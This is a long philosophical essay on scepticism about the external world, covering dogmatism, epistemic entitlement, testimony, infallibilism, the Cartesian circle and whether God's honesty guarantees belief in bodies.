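Pryor defends dogmatism as the natural thing to say about perception, and argues that we should keep the natural view until an objection forces us to abandon it. This cannot refute a sceptic, and he does not claim that it does. He wants only to show the rest of us which premise of the sceptic's argument we can give up. Roger White objects that dogmatism conflicts with the probabilistic account of how evidence should change our beliefs, but *In Defence of Dogmatism* denies that it does.

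### Wright's entitlement

Crispin Wright accepts the demand in step 2 and rejects step 1. He agrees with the sceptic that perception can justify nothing unless we already have a warrant for dismissing the deceiver, but he thinks this warrant need not be evidence. He calls this kind of non-evidential warrant "entitlement" in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004). In *The Perils of Dogmatism* (2007), he acknowledges that if Pryor's kind of answer worked against scepticism in general, entitlement would have no role in answering it.

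Pedersen's *Entitlements, good and bad* summarises the basic idea as the view that certain inquiries depend on basic propositions, which we may trust as long as we have no sufficient reason to think them false. A woman who counts the swans on a lake assumes that her eyes are working. If she doubted this, she would have to doubt whether the count was worth making. Wright also requires that any attempt to justify the proposition rest on further assumptions that are no more secure, so that someone who insisted on justifying every assumption would never finish. The woman could have her eyes tested, but she would then be assuming that she had read the results correctly.

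The added condition prevents entitlement from covering every convenient assumption. A traveller who assumes his train leaves at noon is not entitled to that assumption in Wright's sense, because he could check the timetable, which is more secure than his guess. He has no similar way to check that a demon is not deceiving him.

Critics doubt that this gives us a reason to think the assumption true. We may have to assume that there is no demon before we can investigate anything, but a gambler who must win tonight to pay his debts is no more likely to win because he needs to. Pedersen (2009), in *Entitlement, value and rationality*, considers the reply that trust is a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as the alternative however things turn out. Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement II*, finds a prototype of entitlement in Hans Reichenbach's defence of predicting the future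 from the past. Reichenbach argued that although we cannot prove this method will work, it will work if any method does, so we lose nothing by using it.

Trusting that there is no demon is a riskier bet. People who trust their senses gain many true beliefs if there is no demon and many false ones if there is, while people who withhold judgement gain neither. Trust does at least as well in both cases only if a false belief is no worse than no belief, and the Descartes of the First Meditation would not have agreed to that. In *Entitlement and rationality*, Jenkins (2007) examines several defences of Wright, including one that appeals to the consequences of acceptance, and concludes that none of them shows that accepting propositions like "there is no demon" is epistemically rational.

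### Burge's acceptance principle

Tyler Burge also uses the term "entitlement", but in a different sense. Graham and Pedersen, in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, trace his distinction between entitlement and justification to his article "Content Preservation" (1993). For Burge, a justification consists of reasons available to the person, whereas people can be entitled to a belief without understanding what entitles them to it. A pupil can be entitled to believe her teacher even if she has never thought about why teachers are reliable.

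According to Burge's acceptance principle, a person is entitled to accept anything intelligible that is presented to him as true, unless he has stronger reasons not to. Burge argues that an intelligible message presumably comes from a rational source, and that reason is generally a guide to truth. A hearer can therefore presume that an intelligible message presented as true is true before he knows anything about the speaker. Burge does not base this argument on how often speakers tell the truth.

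Swindlers can also be rational, and reasoning well makes them better liars. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth without regard to anyone's private interest. A lie works against this function, so it needs a special explanation that a true statement does not. This resembles Reid's comparison of lying to medicine. Readers who think of reasoning mainly as a means of getting what one wants will not accept Burge's reply, and his argument leaves open whether an AI system is a rational source.

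The three modern views concern different things that a person may take on trust. Suppose a woman at a railway station sees a clock, and a stranger tells her that her train has gone. On Pryor's view, her experience directly justifies her in believing that something round and white is on the wall. Wright would say that she may rely on the experience only because she is entitled to assume that she is not dreaming or in a demon's power. Under Burge's principle, she is entitled to believe the stranger.

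### Whether testimony has to earn trust

In his essay on miracles, published in 1748, Hume argues that we rely on testimony only because we have observed that people's reports usually agree with the facts. A wise person therefore believes a report to the degree that experience supports it. Hume says that we become suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, stand to gain from being believed, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently.

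Hume's list is sensible, and Reid's own list of what strengthens testimony is much like it. But it is hard to explain how anyone could acquire the record that Hume relies on. Most people believe that Australia exists, that their blood circulates and that they were born on a certain date, yet they have checked hardly any such reports themselves. C. A. J. Coady makes this objection to Hume in *Testimony* (1992). "Our" observation could mean what each hearer has checked alone, which is far too little to support most of what we believe, or what people in general have observed, which the hearer knows about mostly from testimony.

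Elizabeth Fricker defends a more modest version of Hume's view in "Against Gullibility" (1994). She argues that hearers need grounds for thinking that this speaker, on this occasion, is sincere and competent on the subject, but need not prove that testimony in general is reliable. They get these grounds by monitoring the speaker for signs of dishonesty or ignorance. Monitoring need not be deliberate. A customer who would notice if the shopkeeper became evasive is monitoring him even while she thinks about something else. Fricker allows that children begin by simply trusting, but she does not think this gives adults a right to do the same.

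Reid's estimate of how often liars tell the truth shows why she has a point. A man who tells a hundred truths for every lie is right about 99 per cent of the time, if he makes no honest mistakes. But a car dealer's hundred truths may be about the weather, the football and the colour of the seats, and his one lie about the gearbox. Reid himself says people lie when tempted, so a high general rate of truthfulness is poor evidence for statements that the speaker has a motive to falsify. The defender of default trust can answer that a known motive is itself a reason for doubt, so the buyer should not believe the dealer without further support.

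With that answer, the two sides give much the same advice about car dealers, but they differ when the hearer knows almost nothing either way. Suppose a man finds an unsigned note on his doormat that says the water will be off tomorrow morning. Burge would let him believe it straight away. Fricker would require some ground for thinking the writer sincere and informed, and the man cannot watch the writer's face. He probably does have some ground, because he knows that water companies carry out repairs and that few people would gain by inventing them. But he learned most of this from other people, many of whom he never monitored, and it traces back to things he believed as a child simply because someone told him. So Fricker's rule is good advice for an adult, but an adult can follow it only by relying on beliefs that began in uncritical trust.

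### Whether default trust would license any source

One objection is that trusting sources before checking them seems to permit trusting horoscopes and crystal balls too. A horoscope is intelligible and presents its claims as true, so Burge's principle appears to entitle a newcomer to believe it. The usual reply is that default trust lasts only until there is a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the source, and that people soon find many such reasons with horoscopes. The predictions fail, different newspapers print different predictions for the same birthday, and nothing we know about planets explains how they could affect a job interview. Even an adult who has never read a horoscope already has reasons of this sort to doubt one.

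This reply works for horoscopes, which we can compare with the events they predict, but it works less well when the believer's own prejudice has shaped the appearance. Pryor accepts that background beliefs can change what people experience. Someone who thinks an object is a carrot may see it as more orange than they otherwise would. He compares such beliefs to sunglasses, which also affect what we see without being part of our justification for believing it. But suppose a man believes for no good reason that his neighbour hates him, and this makes her neutral face look hostile to him. If experience can represent a face as hostile in the basic way, the look gives him new justification for the belief that produced it. Learning what his prejudice has done would defeat that justification, but he may never learn it. A dogmatist can deny that experience represents hostility in the basic way, but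 the same problem arises for the carrot's colour.

Default trust does not support the demon hypothesis, because our experiences do not represent a demon to us. On Pryor's view, someone may therefore go on believing his senses if he merely knows that a demon is possible, but not if he has real evidence of deception. Pryor imagines a ticker tape appearing at the bottom of a person's field of vision with the words "You are a brain in a vat". That person would need a way to rule out the hypothesis without taking the disputed experiences for granted, and dogmatism does not supply one.

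A careful deceiver would never show his victim such a message. The victim would then have no defeater, and on Pryor's view would still be justified in believing that he had hands. Pryor accepts this result because he thinks our experiences would justify our beliefs however unreliable those experiences were.

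## Whether only demonstration should count

Pryor counts a person as justified in believing he has hands even if a demon is producing his experiences. Descartes and Malebranche wanted a stricter standard for theory, one that would never lead anyone who followed it into error. They disagreed about whether belief in the existence of bodies met that standard.

### The rule of withholding assent

Malebranche's rule is to withhold assent wherever we can. It follows from his view that judging is an act of the will, which accepts or declines what appears to the understanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we have to believe something only when we have perceived every relation that bears on it. Someone who sees that twice two is four has done this. A man who judges that his neighbour is at home because he sees a light in her window has not, since he could still ask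 whether she leaves a lamp on when she goes out. While such questions remain, he is free to suspend judgement, and Malebranche thinks he has a duty to do so.

The rule has considerable advantages. People who follow it will believe less than others do, but they will go wrong only if they can be compelled to assent to something false. The rule also suits anyone building a long theory. Suppose a philosopher relies on 100 independent premises, each with a probability of 99 per cent. The probability that all are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so at least one is probably false. A mathematician who relies on 100 demonstrated premises does not have this problem.

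The rule that only demonstration counts would be disastrous if it applied to action. A pedestrian who hears a lorry coming should step back even without proof that the lorry exists. Descartes restricted his doubt to questions of knowledge, and a defender of the rule needs to do the same.

It is harder to say how we can tell when assent is no longer optional. Malebranche relies on the inward reproaches we feel when we try to doubt something evident. But *After the Fall* (2026) argues that on his view the senses compel assent in much the same way. He holds that a perception obliges the mind to consent when refusing is painful and agreeing is pleasant, and that since Adam's sin, sensory perceptions have come with pleasures and pains that have this force. A man with toothache, for example, will find it uncomfortable to suspend judgement about whether he has teeth. So Malebranche has to distinguish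 the discomfort of resisting reason from that of resisting the senses, and he admits that it can be difficult to tell reason's guidance from prejudice.

According to *Arnauld contre Malebranche* (2017), Arnauld made a related complaint that Malebranche trusted too readily in what seemed evident to him, and so treated a personal conviction as an objective certainty. The same complaint can be made against Arnauld. Both men thought carefully about whether God would be a deceiver if there were no bodies. Arnauld thought he had a demonstration and Malebranche disagreed, so at least one of them was wrong about what was evident.

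### "I know it, but I may be wrong"

Present-day defenders of a strict standard usually begin with the word "know". Infallibilism is the view that a person knows something only if their evidence rules out every possibility of error. Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, observes that it sounds contradictory to say that someone knows something but hasn't eliminated every possibility that it is false. He thinks we are caught between fallibilism and scepticism and calls both mad, though he finds fallibilism "the less intrusive madness".

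In *Concessive Knowledge Attributions Cannot Be Explained Pragmatically*, Stoutenburg gives the example of a speaker who claims to know that his car is outside the library but adds that someone might have stolen it. He argues that if this sounds contradictory, the simplest explanation is that it is, and that knowledge then requires us to eliminate every possibility of error.

Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew offer another fallibilist explanation of the odd sound, based on the rules of conversation. We expect people to tell us as much as they usefully can, so someone who says only that the car might be gone gives the impression of not knowing where it is. On this account, the sentence could be true but misleading. Stoutenburg replies that a speaker can normally correct a misleading impression. Someone who says "I don't like Zeke" can add that he doesn't dislike him either, and the listener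 understands what he meant. But if the car's owner adds "and I really do know that it is still there", the sentence sounds worse.

Jessica Brown suggests that such sentences can sound fine when the possibility is remote enough. Alice might say that she knows Charlie will be on time for the theatre, while admitting that aliens may have abducted him. Stoutenburg doubts that Alice is really admitting anything, since she probably does not regard abduction by aliens as possible. If she has no idea whether Charlie gambles and says instead that his bookie may have kidnapped him, the admission again conflicts with "I know".

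Jason Stanley responds differently. He accepts that these sentences are usually false, but denies that they express what fallibilists believe. That seems reasonable, because "someone might have stolen it" suggests a chance worth considering, whereas a fallibilist need only say that the owner's evidence does not entail that the car is there. *More Clarity about Concessive Knowledge Attributions* (2022) finds virtues and complications in both Rysiew's and Stanley's approaches.

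Even if Stoutenburg is right, his argument does not establish Malebranche's rule. The oddity disappears if we replace "know" with "have good reason to believe". "I have good reason to believe that my car is outside the library, but someone might have stolen it" sounds ordinary. The sceptic's argument was about whether belief in bodies is justified. To get from infallibilism about knowledge to a ban on believing in bodies, we would also need the principle that nobody should believe what they do not know.

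Lewis's lottery example counts against that principle. A man with one ticket does not know that he will lose, however many tickets there are, because he might win. But his justification for believing that he will lose improves as the number of tickets grows, and with ten million it would be strange to criticise him for believing it. The example is also a problem for the view that knowledge is just true belief with a high enough probability. If the man reads the winning number in a newspaper, we would normally say he knows he has lost, even if newspapers misprint more than one number in ten million.

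### The Cartesian circle

Anyone who accepts only demonstrations has to trust their own reasoning, but Descartes imagined a God who could make him go wrong whenever he added two and three. To remove that doubt, he argued that a perfect God exists and would not let his clear and distinct perceptions be false. Arnauld objected, in a passage reprinted in *The Cartesian Circle*, that we can be sure God exists only because we clearly and distinctly perceive it. We would then have to trust these perceptions to prove that God exists, when that proof was supposed to show that we could trust them.

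Descartes replied by distinguishing what we perceive clearly now from what we remember having perceived clearly before. While a geometer attends to the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, he cannot doubt it. Later he may remember only that he proved it, and then he can wonder whether his nature makes him go wrong even about what seems most evident. Descartes holds that knowing God is truthful removes this later doubt. He accepts that an atheist can follow the proof as well as anyone, but says that the atheist's awareness of the result is not true knowledge, because someone could still make him doubt it.

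On this account, the proof that God exists needs no guarantee while Descartes is attending to it, so the circle seems to be broken. But a long proof depends on memory, because by the last line the reader is no longer attending to the first. Descartes could answer that practice lets us take in the whole proof at once, which is plausible for a short proof but less so for the argument of the *Meditations*. A more serious difficulty is that being unable to doubt something while attending to it does not guarantee that it is true. A deceiver who could make two and three seem to add up to five when they did not could also make the mistake irresistible.

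Whether Descartes has an answer depends on what he was trying to do. Ragland and Fulmer, in *The Fourth Meditation and Cartesian Circles*, discuss four interpretations distinguished by Gary Hatfield. Descartes may have wanted only to extend the certainty we feel during a proof to conclusions we later remember. He may have wanted to show that there are no reasonable grounds for doubting clear perceptions. He may have presumed that the intellect, at its best, reaches the truth unless someone gives a compelling reason to think otherwise, in which case he only had to rebut the reasons offered. Or he may have started by doubting reason and tried to prove that it is reliable. He argues in a circle only on the last interpretation, because his proof would have to rely on reason.

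The Fourth Meditation seems to favour that interpretation, because Descartes proves there that clear and distinct perceptions are true, which looks like more than removing a doubt. Ragland and Fulmer disagree. The doubt was that God might have made Descartes so that even his clearest perceptions were false. To rule this out, he must prove that the clearest perceptions of a perfect God's creatures are true, so the proof may be just the last step in removing the doubt. Ragland and Fulmer leave open whether other passages commit him to the circle.

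The interpretations that save Descartes from circularity also make his standard less strict. If he presumes that the intellect is reliable until someone gives grounds for doubting it, his demonstrations rest on default trust, and he needs to explain why the senses don't deserve the same. Reid made this objection. Descartes can reply that reasoning is unavoidable, since even the sceptic relies on it, whereas we can set the senses aside when we do theory. That is a fair argument for trusting reason first. But he can no longer object to the senses merely because a deceiver could have corrupted them, since a deceiver could have corrupted reason too.

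### What happens to science and history

Hardly anything in the natural sciences could meet the standard of demonstration. In *Evidential externalism as an antidote to skepticism?*, Schwarz points out that general relativity and human-caused climate change could both be false even if all the evidence for them were correct. Simpler conclusions don't meet it either. Someone who has seen 112 ravens, all of them black, has good reason to expect the next one to be black, but those observations don't entail that it will be. *Inductive Fallibilism* holds that all inductive reasoning has this limit and that every attempt to escape it must fail. Historical conclusions also fall short of demonstration, since Eusebius could have lied about Constantine, and the histories that helped lead Malebranche's Theodore to faith could be false.

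A defender of the strict standard can reply that the conclusions of science and history are still highly probable, and that this is enough for practical purposes. Many scientists would accept this description of their work. But the ravens seen so far don't demonstrate even that the next raven will probably be black. If we must withhold assent from everything undemonstrated, we must withhold it from this judgement too. Even if the rule let us act without demonstration, we would have no judgements of probability to help us decide what to do.

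If the defender also exempts these judgements because we need them for practical life, the rule no longer stops anyone from judging that bodies almost certainly exist, as long as that judgement has a practical use. The rule would then apply only to a few claims in metaphysics.

The worry about long theories is not a reason to ban probable premises, because a scientist can often directly test a conclusion that depends on 100 uncertain premises. An astronomer who has calculated the date of an eclipse can wait and see whether it happens, so she does not have to trust every step of the calculation. Testing conclusions this way does not help against a deceiver, but it is a good reason to allow probable reasoning within science.

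### When a possibility is a reason for doubt

Leite asks whether anything in ordinary life commits us to the strict standard. He takes from Barry Stroud, author of a 1984 book on scepticism, the view that our ordinary standards are fallibilist. A sceptic who demands absolute certainty therefore cannot claim to hold us to standards we already accept. Leite assumes this view without arguing for it, though "I know it, but I may be wrong" sounds odd, which is some evidence against it. But he also considers a sceptic who does not demand certainty.

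This sceptic holds that if a hypothesis would make us unreliable about some subject, we may believe nothing about that subject until we have evidence from outside it that the hypothesis is false. The rule sounds sensible, since a man who suspects that his thermometer is broken should not rely on its readings to check it. A demon would make us unreliable about the whole external world, so the rule would require evidence against him that did not come from that world.

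Leite's counterexample is the hypothesis that anyone with a brunet parent is terrible at weighing evidence, has badly distorted senses and fills in the gaps by invention. If it were true, the many people with a brunet parent could not rely on anything they might cite against it, including what they see and how they reason. A friend with two blond parents could not help them, because they would still have to hear and assess what she said. They have no independent grounds for rejecting the hypothesis, but they are surely right to dismiss it, since it has nothing in its favour.

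The sceptic might answer that their senses do provide evidence against the brunet hypothesis. Leite replies that we could then say the same about the demon. To treat the two cases differently, the sceptic would need the principle that evidence counts against a hypothesis only if it would still do so were the hypothesis true. That principle would also prevent people with brunet parents from dismissing the brunet hypothesis.

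In another of Leite's examples, someone suggests that George W. Bush is a woman who has deceived everybody. Such deceptions are rare and hard to carry out, but Leite thinks their rarity supports only "probably not". We say flatly that Bush is a man because we also know that there is no reason to believe the suggestion. In ordinary life, we ask whether there is any reason to take a possibility seriously, and if there is none, the possibility does not make us less sure.

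Stroud also asks a more general question, whether we have good reasons for believing anything about the world. Leite grants that we may not use facts about the world to answer it. But failing to answer it under that restriction would not show that we have no reasons. Similarly, someone who speaks only English knows what English words mean, but could not explain their meanings without using any English words.

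Leite makes a good case that we are not already committed to the strict standard. He does not claim to have shown that scepticism is false. Descartes could reply that he never took his standard from ordinary life, but then only people who share his aim of finding unshakeable foundations are obliged to adopt it.

### Counting the hand as evidence

Some philosophers think we can demand that evidence exclude error and still know about bodies, if we count more as evidence. Timothy Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what she knows, so it can include the fact that there is a hand in front of her. John McDowell similarly holds that someone who sees a hand has a reason that a victim of illusion lacks, even if the victim cannot tell the difference. If a person's evidence includes the fact that there is a hand in front of her, it excludes a world without bodies, since such a world has no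 hands, and so she meets the strict standard just by looking.

Schwarz objects with an example. He rolls two dice. If both land on six, he puts a wax apple on his desk. Otherwise he puts a real apple there that looks just like it. His visitor knows the arrangement but has not seen the dice. They landed on three and four, so she is looking at a real apple. If her evidence includes the fact that the apple is real, it entails that the dice did not both land on six. But she can't tell that by looking at the apple. Before she looked, the probability of two sixes was 1 in 36. Since the two apples look the same, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability should still be 1 in 36 after she looks.

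A supporter of Williamson could say that the arrangement is the problem, because the dice could easily have landed differently. Schwarz therefore replaces the dice with a constant of nature, using a wax apple only if the third and fourth decimal digits of the gravitational constant are both nine. They are actually four and three, and could not easily have been anything else. A visitor who doesn't know these digits still cannot learn anything about them from the apple.

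The supporter might reply that the visitor has been warned. If someone walks in and sees an apple, her evidence may include the fact that it is an apple until she hears that it might be wax. This is a reasonable answer for people who have never thought about deceivers. But people who suspect a deceiver are like the warned visitor, and they are the ones who need an answer. Whether they can count the hand as evidence depends on whether they really see one, which is what they are unsure about.

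Schwarz prefers to say that our evidence leaves sceptical possibilities open but makes them improbable. Among the possible worlds that fit our evidence, those in which we are brains in vats start out less probable. Schwarz grants that this is a bias adopted before any evidence, but replies that everyone needs some bias of this kind. Without one, the 112 black ravens would be no evidence about the colour of the next. He is right that we need some bias, but we could have one in favour of regularity among ravens without having one against deceivers who behave regularly. A bias against deceivers needs its own defence, such as the appeal to simplicity.

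### How much depends on the word "know"

Lewis tries to keep infallibilism by pointing out that "every" usually covers a limited range. Someone in a pub who says that every glass is empty does not mean every glass in the world. Likewise, he says that a person knows something if the evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, apart from those we are properly ignoring. For him, evidence eliminates a possibility only if the person's experience and memory would have been different in it, so nobody's evidence eliminates the demon. But people discussing where they parked can properly ignore demons, and can truly say that they know where the car is. Once they start discussing demons, the same words may become false. We can never properly ignore what is actually the case, so a demon's victim does not know that he has hands, even if nobody has ever thought of demons.

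Lewis presents this as an alternative to fallibilism, but *Lewis on fallible knowledge* (2005) argues that it is a form of fallibilism. Both sides could agree about what the theory implies in every case and still disagree about what to call it.

We can find out how much of the larger dispute is only about the word "know" by describing cases without it. Suppose two people leave the library together, and both think there is 1 chance in 1,000 that someone has stolen their car. Both walk to the car park without ringing the police. If one says "We know where the car is" and the other says "We don't", they may disagree only about the word. Malebranche and a defender of probable evidence are sometimes this close. Malebranche says we ought to believe in bodies and that nobody can seriously doubt them, and the defender admits there is no demonstration that they exist.

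They still disagree about whether we should ever fully assent in theory to something we could doubt. To win, Malebranche's side would need a reason for withholding assent that applied more to judgements of probability than to reasoning. The circle and the ravens suggest that such a reason will be hard to find.

Even if we don't require demonstration, belief in bodies may still fail a lower standard, such as a probability of 99 per cent. If our experience is equally likely whether it comes from bodies or from a deceiver, someone who starts out thinking a deceiver as likely as not will stay at 50 per cent, which is too low even for a fallibilist. The defender of probable evidence still has to give that person a reason to start with a different probability. Arnauld's reason would be that God is no deceiver, and he and Malebranche would disagree about how much that rules out even if neither used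 the word "know".

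## How much error a non-deceiver can allow

Arnauld and Malebranche agreed that God is no deceiver, but they knew that people make mistakes. The non-deception principle therefore supports a belief only if its being false would make God a deceiver. The teaching notes *Descartes, Principles I.24-47* distinguish systematic error from occasional error. A perfect being would not make creatures whose faculties never worked properly, but he evidently makes creatures who sometimes go wrong. The line between the two is hard to draw, because people sometimes make mistakes even when they seem to have used their faculties just as they should.

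### Thirst, missing limbs and dreams

Descartes describes a patient with dropsy (an old name for a build-up of fluid in the body) whose throat is dry and who badly wants to drink, though drinking will make him worse. The patient's own nature urges him towards something harmful, whereas someone who takes a distant square tower for a round one has judged hastily. Descartes has less trouble with a man who eats poisoned food because it tastes good. As Falkenstein explains, our senses are not fine enough to detect everything that can hurt us, and God was not obliged to give us unlimited powers.

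In the Sixth Meditation, Descartes concludes that God can't be excused for the patient's thirst merely because a sick body, like a badly made clock, still obeys the laws of nature exactly. He argues that a clock is faulty only by the standards of the people who use it, whereas the thirst really does mislead a mind that depends on it.

His full explanation comes from anatomy. The mind receives signals at only one small part of the brain, and the nerves carry them there like cords. If something tugs the nerve from the foot halfway up the leg, the end in the brain moves exactly as it would if the foot were hurt. Each movement in the brain can produce only one sensation, so the best one for it to produce is the one that most often helps keep a healthy person alive. Suppose a certain movement comes from an injured foot 999 times in 1,000 and from an irritated thigh once. The pain misleads us once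 if God links the movement to pain in the foot, but 999 times if he links it to pain in the thigh. Similarly, a dry throat usually means that the body needs water.

Pain in a missing limb has the same explanation. In *Principles of Philosophy*, Descartes tells of a girl with a diseased hand whose attendants covered her eyes whenever the surgeon came. The surgeon amputated her arm at the elbow because of gangrene, and the attendants put bandages in its place so that she would not know. She went on complaining of pains, now in one finger and now in another. The nerves that once ended in her hand now ended at the elbow, and something there was moving them the way an injury to a finger used to.

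According to Falkenstein, Descartes wanted to show that God could not have joined a mind to a body without making such illusions possible. This is a strong claim about an all-powerful being. An engineer whose alarm gave the same signal for two different faults would fit a second wire, and God could presumably have done something similar. He could also have prevented each false pain by a miracle.

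Doubts about dreaming need a different answer, because a dream can be wrong about everything at once. At the end of the *Meditations*, Descartes answers that memory connects waking experiences, but not dreams, with the rest of life. If a man appeared and vanished, and Descartes could not see where he had come from or gone, Descartes would take the man for a phantom. When he knows where things come from, and his senses, memory and understanding agree about them, he can be sure that he is awake, since God is no deceiver. He adds that we often have to act before we can check so carefully, so we can still be wrong about particular things.

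Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who wrote the Third Objections to the *Meditations*, asked whether someone could dream that his dream fitted with his past. Descartes replied that a dreamer can seem to make the connection without really making it, and will see his mistake when he wakes. This is true of ordinary dreams, but it doesn't help the dreamer while he is asleep. God is still not a deceiver here, because the dreamer will discover the error later. Likewise, the dropsical patient can consult a doctor, and the girl could have taken off the bandages.

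### Malebranche's general laws

Malebranche held that God produces every sensation himself, including the pain in the missing arm and everything we see in a dream, so he could not blame the nerves as Descartes did. Aristes, the pupil in the *Dialogues*, asks why a God who sometimes gives us deceptive sensations could not do so all the time.

In section 9 of Malebranche's sixth Dialogue, Aristes works out an answer that his teacher, Theodore, approves. God gives us sensations by general laws that link them to changes in the brain. When a sleeper's brain changes as it would if he were looking at a horse, God makes him see a horse because the law requires it. God would be responsible for a deception if he separately decided to show this sleeper this horse, but he wills only the law, which is wise and simple, and accepts what follows. Aristes thinks this also explains why God sends rain to ripen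 the fruit and then ruins it with hail.

A town's flood siren works in much the same way. The council has it sound whenever the river rises past a mark, and one night the wake of a passing barge sets it off. People leave their beds for nothing, but the council has not lied to them. God's false alarms are a little harder to excuse, since the council did not know about the barge, whereas God foresees every one and could silence it. Descartes says that no better arrangement was possible. Malebranche replies that it would be unworthy of a wise God to keep interrupting the laws he chose.

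Neither explanation guarantees that a particular belief is true. Theodore accepts that any one body may be a phantom, but not that all of them are.

The general laws give him a reason to treat the two cases differently. They link sensations to changes in the brain, which is a body. In a world without bodies, these laws would never apply, so the error could not be a side effect of them. God would have to give us our sensations for some other reason, and the obvious one is a wish to deceive us.

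But God could have made a different law, under which each sensation followed from earlier ones in a regular order, with no brain involved. Minds under such a law might form the same beliefs about bodies that we do, and God would have willed the order of their experience without willing any single deception. Malebranche's defence of God over dreams would then also excuse God for error about the whole material world. This is a good reason for Malebranche not to call his conclusion a demonstration.

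### Deceiving for someone's good

The errors discussed so far have been by-products of something useful, but Mersenne and Hobbes raised the possibility that God might also deceive people on purpose, for their benefit. In the Second Objections, Mersenne points out that doctors often deceive patients, and fathers their small children, wisely and for their own good, and he asks why God could not do the same. He also cites the Bible, where God has Jonah announce that Nineveh will fall in forty days, and it does not. In the Third Objections, Hobbes argues that if God may deceive us in even one kind of case, Descartes cannot conclude that bodies exist until he has shown that our belief in them is not such a case.

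Descartes answers Hobbes that his proof allows us to go wrong, except where our error would show that God intended to deceive us, since he thinks a God who intended to deceive would be a contradiction. He concedes more to Mersenne, saying he will not criticise those who hold that God can speak untruths through prophets, as doctors do to cure their patients, so long as there is no malice in it. He even volunteers the thirst of dropsy as a case where the nature God gave us really deceives us. He insists only that our clearest and most careful judgements cannot be false if no clearer judgement and no other faculty could correct them.

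These replies make Descartes's position more consistent but harder to defend. If a perfect being can tell a kindly untruth, Descartes can no longer rule out a kindly illusion that bodies exist by arguing that only malice or weakness leads to deception. His case then depends on whether we could correct the error. A good doctor who misleads a patient usually expects the truth to come out in time, and would need a much better excuse for a deception that lasted the patient's whole life. Most people would agree, but this does not prove that God could not have such an excuse.

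Gel (2025), in *Who Knows!*, defends a version of Descartes's view and discusses another troublesome passage, in which God puts a lying spirit into the mouths of prophets. He suggests that the biblical author may not have distinguished between God's deceiving people and God's allowing others to deceive them. The distinction is reasonable, but it threatens Descartes's proof, because if God can let a lying spirit mislead a king without being a deceiver, he might also let a spirit mislead us about bodies.

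Leibniz makes this objection in notes on the *Principles* from around 1692, where he calls the proof weak and says it would have been better not to attempt it. He argues that some being other than God might cause our sensations. God permits other evils for important reasons, so he might permit this error too without being a deceiver, especially since it does us no harm. Or God might supply only the sensations, in which case the false judgement would be our own. Leibniz also suggests that souls might have earned a life among shadows by earlier sins.

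In his paper on real and imaginary phenomena, Leibniz suggests that this life might be a dream from which we wake at death, and argues that God would not be a deceiver if it were. Nobody would call God a deceiver for sending one short, orderly dream, he says, and if souls live for ever, a life on earth is a smaller fraction of a soul's existence than any dream is of a life.

For God's honesty to give us a reason to accept a belief now, Descartes needs God to have given us means of correction that we can use in this life. He could say that an error we discover on waking is still correctable, and so no threat to God's honesty. But if correction can wait until after death, a belief can be false for as long as anyone on earth holds it, and God's honesty no longer gives us a reason to accept it now.

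### Bayle on colour and extension

Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant scholar living in Rotterdam, thought that the followers of Descartes had already admitted an error large enough to ruin the proof. He makes this argument in the article on the Greek sceptic Pyrrho in his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* (1697), partly in the voice of a learned abbé. All but perhaps one in two hundred million of the people who have ever lived have firmly believed that bodies are coloured, and the Cartesians say that this belief is false. So either God deceives people about colour, or he allows this error without being a deceiver.

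If God deceives people about colours, nothing prevents him from deceiving them about extension too, and the second deception would be no less innocent than the first. If he does not, the reason must be that he only makes colours seem to be outside the mind and leaves people to judge whether they are. But he likewise makes it seem that there are extended things and leaves people to judge whether there are. Bayle credits Foucher with this comparison. He adds that the appeal to God's honesty proves too much, because it would show that snow is white in just the way it looks.

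Descartes's best answer is still that reason and experience can correct the belief about colour, and have found nothing to correct in the belief about extension. Bayle's estimate weakens this answer. If God can be honest while nearly everyone lives and dies with a false belief about colour, his honesty requires only that a few people with unusual talent and leisure can find the mistake. Then our failure so far to find a mistake about extension shows little, because anyone able to find one may not have been born yet.

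In 1710 Berkeley argued that reason shows there is no matter outside minds. If he was right, God gave us the means to correct our belief in material bodies, and the non-deception principle never supported that belief. Most philosophers think Berkeley's arguments fail, but Descartes has to show that they fail before he can say the belief is uncorrectable. He cannot use God's honesty to refute them, since the principle applies only to beliefs that nothing in our faculties contradicts.

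### Unknown reasons for deceiving us

Leibniz's remark that God permits other evils for important reasons has a close parallel in recent philosophy of religion. Many people argue that there is probably no God, because much suffering seems to serve no purpose. Sceptical theists reply that we can't judge whether it does. They argue that God knows so much more than we do that our failure to see a reason for some suffering is little evidence that he has none.

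Their critics ask why the same should not apply to deception. Jonbäck quotes Bruce Russell, who argues that if it is unreasonable to believe that God deceives us for some reason beyond our understanding, it is equally unreasonable to believe that such a reason justifies the suffering we see. Stephen Law (2017) defends the objection in *Skeptical theism and Skepticism About the External World and Past* and finds the available replies inadequate. If we cannot tell whether God has a good reason to make us falsely believe in an external world or a past, we seem to have a defeater for everything we believe about either.

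One reply, which Michael Bergmann has defended, is that we can know that we have hands without considering God's reasons. We know this by perception, even if we could not have worked it out from theology. This reply again relies on default trust, and the difficulty is whether ignorance of God's reasons defeats that trust. A shopkeeper who takes a banknote that looks genuine may normally believe that it is. But if he learns that someone in town can print perfect forgeries, and he has no idea whether the forger has made none or most of the notes in circulation, it would be odd for him to remain just as confident that his note is genuine.

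The sceptical theist can answer that the shopkeeper knows forgers usually want to pass their forgeries, whereas nobody has evidence that God wants to deceive. That is fair, but it assumes we know something about what God is likely to want. In any case, Bergmann's reply does not help defend Descartes and Arnauld's proof, because if perception justifies our belief in bodies without relying on God's honesty, the proof is not needed to justify that belief.

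A second reply is that our ignorance of God's reasons is limited. Climenhaga's *If We Can’t Tell What Theism Predicts* quotes Perry Hendricks, who holds that sceptical theism is compatible with knowing that God has no justifying reason for some particular action. We might be unable to judge his reasons for allowing an earthquake and still know that he has no justifying reason to deceive everyone for ever. These claims are consistent, but anyone who makes both has to explain how we can know this about deception when we are so ignorant about earthquakes.

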